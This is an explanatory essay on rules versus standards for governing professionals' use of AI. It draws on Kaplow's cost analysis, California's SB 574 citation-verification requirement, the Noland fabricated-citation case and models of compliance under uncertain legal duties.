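# Broad principles or specific rules for governing AI use in the professions

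## What is the difference between a rule and a general duty?

Members of a regulated profession owe duties to the people who depend on their work. A lawyer must know enough to handle a client's case and must not mislead the judge. A doctor must treat patients with reasonable skill, an auditor must examine a company's accounts with care, and a firm that sells pensions must treat its customers fairly. Most of these duties are older than computers, and hardly any mention a tool. They apply in the same way whether a lawyer drafts by hand or with a language model.

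Professionals now use AI systems for parts of their work, and regulators have to decide how to respond. They can rely on existing duties, perhaps adding advice on how to interpret them, or they can write requirements specifically for AI, such as checking every legal citation before a document goes to court. Legal scholars argued over this kind of choice long before AI, usually under the name "rules versus standards".

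### Before or after people act

Most dictionaries define "rule" with the word "standard" and "standard" with the word "rule", as Louis Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard, remarked in *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997). He distinguished the two only by when their content is settled. A **rule** is a requirement whose content the lawmaker settles before people act, while the content of a **standard** is settled afterwards, case by case, by a court or other decision-maker. For example, a state that wants to keep poisons out of the water supply can make a rule that lists the substances nobody may release. Or it can set a standard that forbids the release of "hazardous substances" and let a court decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

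A **general duty** is a standard that every member of a profession owes, whatever tools they use. Examples are competence (having and using the knowledge, skill and care that the work needs), candour (being truthful) and confidentiality. A **principle** is a standard that a regulator writes at a high level, and the term is most common in finance. Julia Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, described the eleven Principles for Business of the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator. They were very general, used qualitative terms instead of numbers, stated their purpose, and dealt mainly with behaviour (integrity, skill, care and fairness to customers). **Guidance** is a regulator's or professional body's published view of what a duty requires. It is usually not binding by itself.

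Kaplow added that the difference is one of degree and depends more on what people understand in advance than on the wording. If everyone knows that the court will follow a recent government study of dangerous substances, the vague ban works almost like a rule with the study written into it. This matters for professions because their governing bodies publish so much guidance. Guidance on what "competent" means in effect turns part of the standard into a rule, without legislation, if lawyers can predict that a disciplinary panel will follow it. Otherwise, even very detailed guidance leaves them guessing.

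### One obligation in three forms

Lawyers in most American states have a duty to be competent under a provision called Rule 1.1. The version in North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.1 Competence* (2016) begins, "A lawyer shall provide competent representation to a client." An official comment lists factors to weigh, including the complexity of the matter, the lawyer's experience, the preparation the lawyer can give the matter, and whether it was feasible to bring in a specialist. *The Duty of Competence in the New Normal* points out that the rules do not define "competent" and that the comments are not binding.

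A lawyer might ask a language model for cases that support an argument and put five of them into a brief. When the lawyer files the brief, nobody has yet decided whether this was competent. A disciplinary body will decide if someone complains, and a court will decide if the client loses money and sues. Either can consider all the circumstances, including how well the lawyer knew the field, how reliable the tool was, and how much was at stake.

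California's Senate Bill 574, which became law on 30 September 2026, requires attorneys to take reasonable steps to verify what a generative AI system produces and to correct anything wrong or invented, according to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). The statute settles in advance that lawyers must check AI output of every kind, but not how much checking is enough, so it is still a standard, though one with a narrower subject. Reading every source in full would surely be enough, and sampling the sources or running a second tool over the first one's work might be. Because the duty belongs to the body of law under which the State Bar regulates attorneys, it will mostly be disciplinary authorities who decide, after the event, whether a lawyer did enough.

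**"Personally check every citation before filing."** The same statute also bars any paper filed in court from including a citation that an attorney responsible for the paper has not personally verified, whether or not AI supplied it. The legislature has already decided most of the question, so a judge needs to find out only whether the attorney checked. Reasonably trusting someone else to do it is not a defense. ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification into statute* explained in August 2026 that the provision is placed among the existing rules on signing court papers. The judge can therefore use the sanctions already attached to those rules.

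The added certainty has drawbacks. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel objected, in an analysis that ComplexDiscovery reported, that the signing attorney can no longer leave cite-checking to junior staff, which could make legal services more expensive. If the junior would have checked just as well, the rule is *over-inclusive*, meaning that it forbids harmless conduct. It is also *under-inclusive*, meaning that it misses harmful conduct. It does not cover requests for evidence between the parties, and a brief with perfect citations can still misstate the facts. The general duty to "take reasonable steps" covers both cases whenever the lawyer has used AI.

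Even the citation rule leaves a question open. An earlier draft required that the attorney had "personally read and verified" each citation, but legislators struck out "read" in August. It is therefore unclear whether the attorney must still read the case or only confirm that it exists and contains the quoted words. A judge will have to decide, probably after a lawyer has misinterpreted the rule.

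Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, called the danger of such a guess "interpretative risk". In practice, a reading is wrong when the final arbiter disagrees with it, and the arbiter may be a court, a regulator, an ombudsman, or all three in different settings. Broader wording exposes the professional to more of this risk. The number of arbiters also matters. The Financial Services Authority had extensive enforcement powers and the ordinary courts played little part, so it largely decided what its own principles meant, subject to appeal to a tribunal. An American lawyer answers to a trial judge, a disciplinary body and possibly a civil court, which may disagree with one another.

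### Precision, length and binding force

Kaplow thought that how finely a law distinguishes between cases is a separate matter from when somebody draws the distinctions, so a rule can be detailed and a standard can be crude. Tax codes consist of rules, and they are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked what a taxpayer ought to pay. Negligence is a standard, but in a dispute over a modest sum nobody commissions a stack of expert reports, and the judge does not spend weeks weighing every factor. In California's statute, the citation rule is one sentence, while the rule on what lawyers may not type into an insufficiently protected AI system depends on a long list of data, from driver's license numbers to the phone numbers of witnesses.

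Whether a requirement is binding is also separate from how specific it is. The duty to be competent is among the vaguest legal requirements, yet a lawyer can lose a licence for breaching it. The State Bar of California's *Generative AI Practical Guidance* is much more detailed but only advisory. It says that competence takmore than weeding out false results, and that a lawyer must keep control of strategy and judgment and understand a system's data sources, limits and material risks before using it on legal work. Black noted that some of the British financial regulator's binding rules, such as the one on suitability, were as general as its principles, so legal status did not distinguish the two.

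A regime built on principles can also be detailed. Rules and guidance nearly always accompany the principles, and the Financial Services Authority's ran to several thousand pages. The choice between principles and rules is therefore about particular kinds of conduct, and seldom about a whole system.

### How a profession is governed

The law reserves some work for licensed people, and a licensing body decides who gets and keeps a licence. A code of conduct sets out the general duties. Disciplinary bodies hear complaints and can reprimand, suspend or expel. Clients and patients who suffer loss can sue for negligence, and the court asks whether the professional met the *standard of care*, the level of care the law expects of a reasonably competent practitioner. The American Bar Association treats civil remedies for negligence and disciplinary sanctions as parts of one system, listing both among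 its regulatory objectives (reproduced in Slaw's *Unmet Legal Needs*, 2016). Courts also have their own powers over whoever appears before them. Within firms, senior people supervise junior ones and set house policies.

Only some of these can produce a binding rule about AI.

- **Legislatures** plainly can, and they can reach people whom no professional code touches. In *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), the Governor of California announced the lawyers' statute together with new laws on medicine. One protects doctors' freedom to use their own judgment when AI tools are part of patient care. Another obliges the developers of such tools to take reasonable steps against known or predictable bias, which is a standard in statutory form.
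- **Professional bodies** vary. The State Bar of California can issue guidance alone, but it needs the state's Supreme Court to change the code. In 2026 one of its committees proposed AI amendments to the comments on six conduct rules, and those too need the court's adoption. A financial regulator such as the Financial Services Authority had wide powers to write binding rules itself.
- **Courts** can regulate what comes before them. Under Santa Clara County Superior Court's *General Court and Administration Local Rules*, anyone who uses generative AI for a submission must review it for accuracy, including people who have no lawyer. Courts regulate their own staff as well: a statewide rule from California Courts (2025) makes any court that permits generative AI adopt a policy under which judges and staff take reasonable steps to verify the output.
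- **Disciplinary panels and negligence courts** judge past conduct. They cannot issue a code for AI, though their decisions pile up into something that resembles one.
- **Firms** can set rules as strict as they like, for their own people.

A judgment can also punish a past act and clarify what is expected of others in future. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief full of fabricated quotations. Daily Journal's *AI, ethics and the lawyer's duty after Noland* quotes the court's statement that no filing should contain citations the attorney has not "personally read and confirmed as accurate". That clarification came too late for the lawyer in the case, but every lawyer who read the judgment had it before acting. A year later the legislature enacted a similar requirement.

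### What AI does in professional work

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write text in response to a question or instruction. Professionals use such models to search, summarise, draft and analyse. Legal Tech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026) describes a March and April 2026 survey of 1,816 people in law, tax, audit, compliance and related fields across 62 countries, 74% of whom used AI tools several times a week. In Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), 40% of professionals said their organisation used generative AI, up from 22% a year earlier, and 80% of the lawyers who used it did so for legal research. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to these professions, so the figures deserve a little caution, but use is almost certainly growing.

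An AI agent goes further, carrying out a task of many steps with tools such as databases and email and little human direction. Agents were less common in the same report. Furman reports in *Law Firms and Legal Departments Dip Toes Into Agentic AI* that 15% of more than 1,500 organisations were already using them and nearly a third had no plans to. AI has also begun to decide disputes. Since November 2025 the American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator for construction cases decided on documents alone, with a human arbitrator reviewing and authorising each outcome.

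These systems' errors are hard to catch because they do not look like errors. A tired trainee who has not done the research tends to leave traces, such as a gap, a hedge or a citation with the page missing. A language model can invent a case complete with plausible parties, a court, a year and a quotation in good judicial prose. The *Noland* court warned that such text can look polished and authoritative and be entirely false. Polish is no longer even weak evidence of care, so a reader has to check the source, which uses up some of the time the tool saved.

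### Two positions

One view is that existing duties already cover the use of AI. When the bill passed, Holland & Hart wrote in *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* that Californian lawmakers "are not writing on a blank slate". A lawyer who files an invented case has breached the duty of competence, and probably the duty of candour, whether a machine or a careless clerk invented it. Duties that don't mention technology also don't have to be rewritten when it changes.

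The other view is that AI needs its own rules, because professionals using an unfamiliar tool should not have to learn what "competent" means from a disciplinary hearing. Senator Tom Umberg, who wrote the California bill, told a committee that he had seen a citation to a nonexistent section of the state's code, and that it was therefore appropriate to "put this in law". Robert Breedon, a partner at the law firm Gowling WLG who generally supports principles, offers a better argument for rules. He thinks principles work for English solicitors largely because most solicitors already have an intuitive sense of acceptable conduct. That shared sense may be missing in a field as new as AI. Partners know from long experience how far to trust a second-year associate, but few have comparable experience with a model released last month. Even so, Breedon suspects principles may still be the least bad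 option for AI.

California's legislature used both approaches, requiring "reasonable steps" for AI output in general and setting a fixed rule for citations. The choice between them depends on whether a general duty guides the conduct well or leaves dangerous doubt, and the answer may change as AI improves. Requiring a human to check every citation makes sense while people catch fabrications that machines miss. If machines become better at checking, the human check will still be required until the legislature amends the rule. Courts and disciplinary bodies can change what counts as "reasonable steps" without a vote, though how soon they do so depends on how quickly they notice the improvement.

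## When is it cheaper to write the rule in advance?

A legislature can work out what careful use of AI requires once, before anyone acts. Otherwise each lawyer or doctor has to work it out separately, and a court does it again when something goes wrong. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the two arrangements by what they cost and how well people behave under them.

### Drafting, learning and judging

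Kaplow considers three stages of a law. A lawmaker drafts it, people find out what it requires and then act, and a court or other body judges some of what they did.

A rule costs more to write than a standard. In Kaplow's example of water pollution, a government has to pay for studies of which substances are dangerous, and in what amounts, before it can list them. It can enact a vague ban without knowing any of this yet. But a standard costs more to interpret, both for the people who must follow it and for the courts. A factory manager can look up a solvent on a list in a minute, but under the vague ban the manager has to commission tests or pay a lawyer to predict what a court would say. If the case gets to court, the judge hears much the same evidence again.

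So the extra cost of a rule is paid once, while the extra cost of a standard recurs with every act and every case. Kaplow concluded that rules tend to do better where people do the same thing often, and standards where conduct varies so much that each situation is rare. In his example, many small businesses have to dispose of dry-cleaning and car fluids. Few could work out the environmental effects themselves, and it would be wasteful for each to pay for the same answer. But with a rarely used chemical, a government might study every disposal method and then find that most were never used.

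"Often" here refers to how often people act, which can be very different from how often they sue. A clear rule may lead huge numbers of people to comply cheaply and produce very few court cases. Negligence cases are very common, but some arise from a combination of events that nobody would have thought to write a rule about. A rising count of court decisions on AI errors is therefore weak evidence for a rule. Better evidence would be how often professionals do the thing in question and how similar the instances are.

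The full calculation depends on whether people take legal advice, and Eric Posner's *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* works through the possibilities in Kaplow's model. If nobody takes advice, the legislature compares the one-off cost of making the rule with the cost of a court decision multiplied by the number of accidents it expects. If everybody takes advice under either a rule or a standard, the legislature must also count what they spend on lawyers. Perhaps most realistically, people will look up a rule but won't pay for a prediction about a standard. The rule then changes what they do, and the legislature must add the value of the better precautions. Real populations include a mix of all these people.

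### Why the uninformed may do better with a rule

A court that applies a standard can tailor its decision to all the facts of a case, but Kaplow pointed out that the tailoring affects conduct only if people can foresee it. Suppose a disciplinary panel would treat a lawyer more leniently for relying on a specialist legal database than on a general chatbot, and more leniently still if little was at stake. A sole practitioner who has never read a disciplinary decision will not adjust to any of that, but can follow an instruction to check every citation. A fairly crude rule may therefore produce better behaviour than a subtle standard, because fewer people give up harmless conduct out of fear and fewer go ahead with harmful conduct in the mistaken belief that nobody will punish it.

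People also differ in whether it is worth their while to find out what the law is. In Kaplow's account, those with little to gain from an activity just avoid it, those with a great deal to gain go ahead and take the risk, and the people in between pay for advice. A firm that expects AI to halve its costs might thus adopt it without asking many questions, while a solicitor who would save ten minutes on a letter leaves it alone. (Legal uncertainty can make people too careful as well as too careless, and which of these happens is an empirical matter.)

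Similarly, complicated rules are less of a burden than they look, because only the people who do the regulated activity need to learn them. Kaplow imagined detailed regulations on the routes that trucks with hazardous loads may take. Most drivers never carry such loads and would ignore the regulations without harming anyone, while the few who carry them every week would learn the details.

### What makes a rule precise

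Economists studied the precision of laws before Kaplow did. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), Ehrlich and Posner (Richard Posner, not the critic of Kaplow) treated precision as something a lawmaker should choose to keep the legal system's total costs down. Diver took up the idea in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) but divided precision into three qualities. A rule is *transparent* if its words have a well-defined meaning that its audience shares, *accessible* if people can apply it to a real situation without much trouble, and *congruent* if its results match what the lawmaker was trying to achieve.

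Diver's example was the retirement of airline pilots. The lawmaker wants pilots to stop flying when the risk of an accident costs society more than training a replacement would. One rule grounds everyone at sixty, as American aviation regulations had done since 1959. It is perfectly clear, but it grounds many safe pilots and may miss some dangerous younger ones. A second rule grounds anyone who poses an "unreasonable" risk. This sounds close to the aim, but people will interpret it in very different ways. A third rule uses tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but they would be tedious to apply.

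Diver thought every version of the rule would have at least one of these faults. If the lawmaker keeps the age limit and exempts fit sixty-year-olds, somebody has to define "fit". "Reasonably healthy" is vague again, a weightlifting test has little to do with flying, and a proper medical definition brings back the tables. Attaching a list of factors to the vague version doesn't help much either, because nobody knows how much each factor weighs. The official comment on lawyers' competence has this weakness. A lawyer can't work out from its list of factors whether to trust a language model's summary of a contract.

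Judging any of these qualities from the wording alone is also unsafe. If everyone in aviation understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "over sixty", the vague version would be as transparent as the age limit. Diver suggested giving hypothetical cases to a sample of a rule's audience and measuring how far they agreed with one another (transparency), how far they agreed with the lawmaker (congruence) and how long they took (accessibility). He considered these measures expensive proxies, but a modest version seems feasible for a draft AI rule addressed to a single profession. It would show, for example, whether lawyers agree on what "verified" means before a court has to interpret it.

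Diver sorted the effects of precision under four headings, based loosely on Ehrlich and Posner's: how many people comply, in how many cases the rule produces the wrong result, what it costs to make, and what it costs to apply. He pointed out that when people misunderstand a vague standard, it forbids harmless conduct or permits harmful conduct just as a bad rule would, even if its wording seems to fit every case. Making the text more exact replaces mistakes by readers with mistakes by the drafter.

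Which heading matters most depends on the subject. Diver expected clear rules for harmful conduct that is easy to hide, such as overfishing, and for agencies with many cases. Of the four agencies whose penalties he studied, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had the largest caseload and the most transparent penalty standard. He expected flexible or very intricate law where putting a case in the wrong category has serious consequences. He expected legislatures to write vague laws because many members with different values have to agree on the wording. California's statute partly fits that last prediction. Hardly anybody favours invented cases, so legislators could probably agree on a firm rule about citations more easily than on how much checking all other AI output needs. For that output, they required "reasonable steps".

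### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a rule on some professional use of AI costs $1,800,000 more to draft than a standard would. The rule then saves an average of $80 each time a professional uses AI in that way, because people need less legal advice and courts and disciplinary bodies have less to decide. The rule pays for itself after 22,500 uses ($1,800,000 divided by $80).

The number of acts needed each year depends on how long the rule remains suitable. If it lasts five years, 4,500 acts a year are enough to reach 22,500. If new software makes it obsolete after six months, all 22,500 must occur in that time, a rate of 45,000 a year.

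The rule may also fit badly from the start. It might require an expensive check that does nothing in some cases, or miss some errors that a court applying a standard would have caught. Say this costs an average of $30 per act more than the mistakes people would make under the standard. The net saving is then $50, and the threshold rises to 36,000 acts. If *F* is the extra drafting cost, *s* the saving per act and *m* the extra cost of poor fit, the number of acts needed is

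*n* = *F* / (*s* − *m*).

When *m* reaches $80, the rule saves nothing per act, so no number of acts can recover the cost of writing it. Above $80, each additional act increases the loss.

| How long the rule stays apt | Cost of poor fit per act | Acts needed | Acts needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | $0 | 22,500 | 4,500 |
| Six months | $0 | 22,500 | 45,000 |
| Five years | $30 | 36,000 | 7,200 |
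| Six months | $30 | 36,000 | 72,000 |
| Any period | $80 or more | No number is enough | No number is enough |

A rule usually becomes outdated gradually. Suppose instead that the cost of poor fit starts at zero and rises steadily by $20 per act each year as the technology changes. The rule still saves money for four years, but the savings shrink and average $40 per act. It must cover 11,250 acts a year to recover its drafting cost in that time. After four years it loses money on every act. If the legislature leaves it in place for eight years, the later losses cancel all the earlier savings, however many people the rule covers. Whether a rule is worth writing can therefore depend on whether the legislature repeals it in time.

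### Law in a changing environment

Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, put change at the centre of their model of how specific laws should be. They were writing about Europe, where lawmakers were considering whether to harmonise and perhaps codify parts of private law, and had to decide how much detail to give judges. In the model, the lawmaker chooses a degree of specificity, which depends mainly on the volume of litigation and how fast the law goes out of date. More litigation favours more specific law, because the cost of working out the detail is spread over more cases, while faster change favours less specific law, because the detail has less time to be useful.

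Fon and Parisi's result is similar to the example, but they count litigation, whereas most of the saving from a good AI rule for the professions would come from people who never go to court. A lawmaker who looked only at the number of disputes would therefore write too few rules.

A rule may still be better than a standard when circumstances change rapidly. Kaplow observed that a rule can guide people until the lawmaker revises it. Tax and environmental codes seem to change at least as fast as the way courts apply negligence law. A large shift in technology may make it obvious how a court would now apply a standard, but the need to amend a rule would be just as obvious.

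The break-even point then depends on the price of an amendment. If a regulator can update the rule that goes out of date every six months for $200,000 each time, nine updates over five years bring the total to $3,600,000, and the rule needs 9,000 acts a year to break even. It would need 45,000 if each update meant rewriting the rule at full cost. A court that can amend its own local rules is in a better position than a legislature that has to find time for another bill, and the threshold will fall further if AI makes drafting cheaper.

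### Precedent: how a standard becomes a rule

Courts also make rules, in a sense, without setting out to. When a court decides a case under a standard and states a proposition that will govern later cases, it settles some of the standard's content in advance. Kaplow described precedent as converting a standard, perhaps only partly, into a rule. Less authoritative statements, such as a passing discussion in a judgment or an announcement by an enforcement agency, can have some of the same effect. *Noland*, the Californian case about fabricated quotations, converted a small part of the duty of competence into a rule.

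Kaplow was sceptical of waiting for a court to set the rule in a real case, even though waiting seems cautious. Somebody still has to decide the rule's content, so waiting doesn't avoid most of that work, and everyone has to do without guidance until the precedent arrives. The one real advantage of delay is information, but a single case supplies only one data point, and only when an injured person happens to sue. Kaplow thought it would often be better to commission a study at the outset. This seems right for fabricated citations, because researchers can measure how often a language model invents cases by asking it for some, without waiting for a lawyer to submit one to a court.

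The information a case supplies may also be misleading. Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, argued that settling a particular dispute biases judges when they make a rule for others. Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, found this argument persuasive as a warning but too severe as a judgment of the common law. The cases on AI errors do look unrepresentative. The lawyer before the judge has usually checked very little, so the judge has no particular reason to consider a firm with a careful junior and a good checking program, even though a broadly worded precedent will bind that firm too.

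Courts also do not seem to create precedents when it would be efficient. According to Posner, a court may derive a rule from earlier cases with similar facts if they came out the same way, but falls back on a standard if the cases are few or inconsistent. That would produce firm rules about mistakes lawyers have made many times and vague standards for anything new.

Precedents also lose value over time, and Kaplow mentioned that William Landes and Richard Posner compared a body of precedent to a stock of capital that depreciates. A decision about the reliability of a particular kind of AI tool could lose its value very quickly.

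A court that applies a new interpretation to the case before it is judging past conduct. Kaplow's discussion of retroactive law suggests when this makes sense. If a government learns that a product was dangerous all along, liability for earlier sales gives manufacturers a reason to think about safety before the government does. If a substance becomes harmful only because farmers have started to grow a new crop, punishing those who used it earlier serves no purpose. Suppose a court in 2028 decides that competent lawyers run their briefs through a checking program. It would make sense to hold a lawyer to that standard for a brief filed in 2026 if good, affordable programs existed at the time, but not if they first appeared in 2027.

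### Citing a case and delegating a matter

Lawyers cite cases constantly and in much the same way each time. If 10,000 lawyers each file five briefs a year, the rule covers 50,000 acts a year, more than the example requires even for a rule that lasts only six months. The rule is also fairly easy to draft, because the legislature can state the requirement in a sentence and everybody already agrees on what a genuine citation is.

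However, the requirement has two parts, and one will become outdated sooner than the other. The first part, that the cited case must exist and contain the quoted words, doesn't depend on how the lawyer found the case, so no new model will make it obsolete. The second part is the method, which in California is a personal check by a responsible attorney. As checking software improves, that check will still add cost to every filing but prevent fewer and fewer errors, much like the rule in the example whose fit worsens by $20 a year. A rule that bans false citations and leaves the method open would stay useful longer. But it would do less to prevent the mistake, because lawyers who file invented cases generally believe the cases are real, and an instruction to check gives them a way to catch the error.

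Deciding whether a real case supports the argument, however, takes legal judgment, and the answer varies with every brief, so the model implies that a standard is the better choice.

Suppose lawyers hand whole matters to AI agents. One agent might collect documents for a divorce, another might negotiate a lease by email, and a third might search for earlier patents. They can go wrong in different ways, by leaking a secret, making a promise the client never authorised, or overlooking something. If lawyers in one state delegate 20,000 matters a year, divided evenly among forty kinds, each kind occurs 500 times. If a separate rule for each kind cost as much as the rule in the example, each rule would take 45 years to pay for itself, and the agents would have changed completely long before then.

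A single rule for all forty kinds would apply to 22,500 acts in little more than a year, but it would probably fit most of them poorly. Requiring a person to approve every step would remove much of the reason for using an agent to collect documents. A review of only the final result would come too late for the lease, because the agent would already have sent the emails. The cost of poor fit could easily exceed $80 per act, so under the model a standard such as reasonable supervision is cheaper for delegation as a whole.

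Rules may still make sense for some of the steps an agent takes. An agent handling a divorce and one handling a lease may both file papers with a court, send client data to an outside company, or pay out money. Those steps are frequent and fairly uniform even though the matters are not. How often conduct occurs depends on how narrowly a lawmaker defines it, and one who asks only whether "the use of agents" needs a rule has probably defined it too broadly.

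### Where the model runs out

Posner's main objection was that no legislature has the figures the model needs, such as the cost of legal advice, the number of accidents with and without a rule, and how many people would look the rule up. A legislature could hold hearings to find out, but hearings thorough enough to supply all these figures would also show it what the rule should be, and then it might as well enact one. Before holding narrower hearings, it would have to decide whether they were worth the money, which is another calculation with its own costs, and so on indefinitely. Posner thought that in practice legislatures and courts mostly copy earlier law. The Californian provision on citations, which resembles a sentence in *Noland*, is consistent with his view.

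Posner accepted that models can still be useful for drawing attention to the right variables, although he doubted that this defence worked here. It seems to work tolerably well for the two AI tasks. Nobody knows whether the true saving per citation is $80 or $8, but citations are so common, and delegations of any one kind so rare, that rough guesses are enough to tell the two cases apart. Rough guesses would not be enough for tasks that fall between these two, such as summarising a medical record.

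**Who pays.** The model counts everyone's costs, but Kaplow acknowledged, citing Diver, that regulators may care more about what they spend themselves than about what they cause others to spend. Suppose that of the $80 saved per act, professionals and their clients save $70 and the regulator saves $10 on hearings. If the regulator considers only its own budget, it needs 180,000 acts before the rule pays for itself, eight times the true figure, and it will tend to leave a vague standard in place. The bias can also favor rules. A disciplinary body with a long queue of cases may prefer a rule because violations are easy to prove, while clients pay for checks that achieve nothing. Lawyers have a further conflict of interest, since clearer law can reduce the demand for legal advice.

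Kaplow's lawmaker can pay for research to find the right requirement. In *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) considered the case where only firms know their compliance costs. In their main example, a regulator must set one minimum level of capital, high or low, for all banks. A high level makes the financial system safer, but the benefit exceeds the cost for only some banks. With a rule, the regulator has to guess how many banks are in each group. With a standard, it tells banks to take due care, observes how much capital they choose to hold, and then decides what due care means.

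Suppose, for illustration, that high capital brings a benefit of 100 per bank and costs either 60 or 160. A rule requiring high capital then makes sense only if more than 60% of banks have the low cost. A regulator that guesses 50% will leave the requirement low. If the true figure is 80%, society misses an average gain of 20 per bank. A regulator that had waited and watched might have discovered that the guess was wrong.

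If the regulator waits to set a rule, some banks will do more than turns out to be necessary, and others will do too little and have to adjust later, when it costs more. Kotowski and colleagues also found that if changing course later is very expensive, a single dominant bank can deliberately keep its capital low, knowing that the regulator will not think it worthwhile to force a change. In that case, the regulator would do better to commit to a rule at the start. When there are many small banks, none can influence the outcome alone, and what the regulator learns by waiting is often worth the cost of the adjustments.

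The professions have a similar problem, because firms know far better than regulators what it costs to have a person review AI output. Thousands of small law offices can't sway the standard, but a few very large firms might be able to. If they build their systems with no point at which a person can step in, a regulator may later find it too disruptive to require one. Kotowski and colleagues also assume that the regulator can see what everyone does. Financial supervisors come closer to that than a disciplinary body, which mostly sees lawyers who have drawn complaints, so the case for watching first is weaker in law than in finance.

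Writing the rule in advance can be cheaper when a harm is too severe to learn from. Courts give a standard its content by deciding cases, and a case usually requires that something has already gone wrong. That is tolerable when the harm is a wasted hearing. But suppose a use of AI causes a $20 million loss once in every 100,000 acts. The expected loss is $200 per act, more than all the legal savings in the example. A rule that halved the risk would save a further $100 per act, for a total of $180, and would pay for itself after 10,000 acts. Courts could hardly discover this risk from experience, because at 4,500 acts a year they would see such a loss about once in 22 years.

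Kotowski and colleagues remark that liability fails when a firm's risky conduct could endanger a whole industry or economy, because the firm could never pay for the harm. If courts enforce a standard only through damages, such a firm has too little reason to be careful, even if it understands the standard perfectly.

Severe potential harm does not always justify a simple rule, though. As Diver noted, the law needs to be flexible or very detailed when misclassification does serious damage, and a mistake can include forbidding something valuable. If an AI tool detects cancers that doctors overlook, a badly designed restriction on it could also lead to deaths. Lawmakers need to know a good deal about the tool before patients depend on it, and they have to learn this from tests, because court cases would provide the information only after the harm had happened.

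## How do people behave under vague and precise requirements?

In his comparison, Kaplow treats legal uncertainty mainly as an expense, because people either pay for advice or act without it. Uncertainty also changes how much care people take. Economists have modelled this effect, and other researchers have looked for it among company accountants, nursing-home inspectors and volunteers in experiments.

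### Too much caution or too little

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, asked how a profit-maximising person behaves when a court will set the exact standard only afterwards. They found that this uncertainty has two opposing effects. A careless person may escape liability, which weakens the incentive to take care. But each extra precaution also lowers the chance of being found liable, so taking more care than the risk justifies can be profitable.

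Suppose a professional can spend 10, 12 or 14 on checking a piece of work. The right amount is 12, because spending another 2 would cost more than the harm it would prevent. The duty requires only "reasonable care", so the professional has to guess where a court would draw the line. If somebody examines the case, the chance of having to pay 100 is 40% after spending 10, 15% after spending 12, and 5% after spending 14. The table adds the expected payment to the cost of checking.

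| Cases examined | Spend 10 | Spend 12 | Spend 14 | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 50 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| One in ten | 14 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 12 |
| One in twenty | 12 | 12.75 | 14.25 | 10 |

The duty is worded the same in every row, but the professional takes too much care in the first row and too little in the last. The professional chooses 12 only if somebody examines between 8% and 20% of cases.

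Now suppose a clear rule requires spending 12. Anyone who spends 10 is certain to pay 100 if somebody examines the case, and anyone who spends 12 pays nothing. The professional will spend exactly 12 as long as somebody examines more than one case in fifty. So a clear rule can work with much weaker enforcement than a vague duty can, provided the legislature knows 12 is the right amount.

Bigger penalties can make up for weak detection, but it is easy to set them too high. The traditional advice in law and economics is to divide the penalty by the probability of punishment. If one case in twenty is examined, a regulator might therefore raise the penalty from 100 to 2,000. That reproduces the first row of the table, and the professional overspends, when doubling the penalty to 200 would have been enough. Calfee and Craswell showed that the traditional multiplier is correct only in special cases,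 because it ignores how much people can lower their risk by taking more care.

In their general model, *x* is how risky a person's conduct is, *B*(*x*) is the benefit to that person, and *L*(*x*) is the expected harm to others. *F*(*x*) is the probability that the court will set the limit below *x* and make the person pay for the harm. The person maximises *B*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*(*x*). At the level that is best for society, *x*\*, the person's gain from taking slightly more risk is

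[1 − *F*(*x*\*)]*L*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*)*L*(*x*\*).

The first term is the extra harm the person does not expect to pay for. The second is the increased chance of having to pay for all the harm. People take too little care if the first is larger and too much if the second is larger.

Uncertainty about a legal standard can make people careless or overly cautious, and these effects need not cancel out even if courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient. Excessive caution depends on how much a person loses by crossing the line only slightly. If courts charged people only for the harm beyond what lawful conduct would have caused, uncertainty could lead only to carelessness. Professional discipline is closer to the opposite case, since a lawyer can lose a licence, and with it a livelihood, over a breach that did little damage. Fear of risk makes people even more cautious.

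Regulators also tend to pursue the worst offenders first. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) reports a theoretical result that legal uncertainty harms firms when bigger deviations make enforcement more likely. Such targeting may improve conduct, though. If regulators examined one in five of the professionals who spent 10, but only one in twenty of the others, spending 10 would cost 18 in total and the professional would spend 12 instead.

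All this assumes that people weigh their chances of being caught and punished. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, a study of nursing-home managers, gives that assumption mixed support. It found some evidence that managers complied more when they thought detection was more certain. But neither the certainty nor the severity of sanctions predicted compliance, and the total loss that managers expected from sanctions did not explain it either. The study therefore gives more support to the advice to worry about detection than to fine adjustments of penalties.

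### Judging oneself and judging others

People also misread vague duties in predictable ways. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, added findings from psychology to the economic comparison. One is *self-serving bias*, the tendency to interpret ambiguous information in one's own favour. In one set of experiments, people playing the plaintiff or the defendant read the same facts about a lawsuit, and each group thought the facts favoured its own side. A lawyer who has saved three hours by using AI will probably find it easy to believe that skimming the result was reasonable. The bias should also send more disputes to court, because each side expects to win.

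This works against the caution that Calfee and Craswell expected from people who dislike risk. Korobkin did not claim to know which is stronger.

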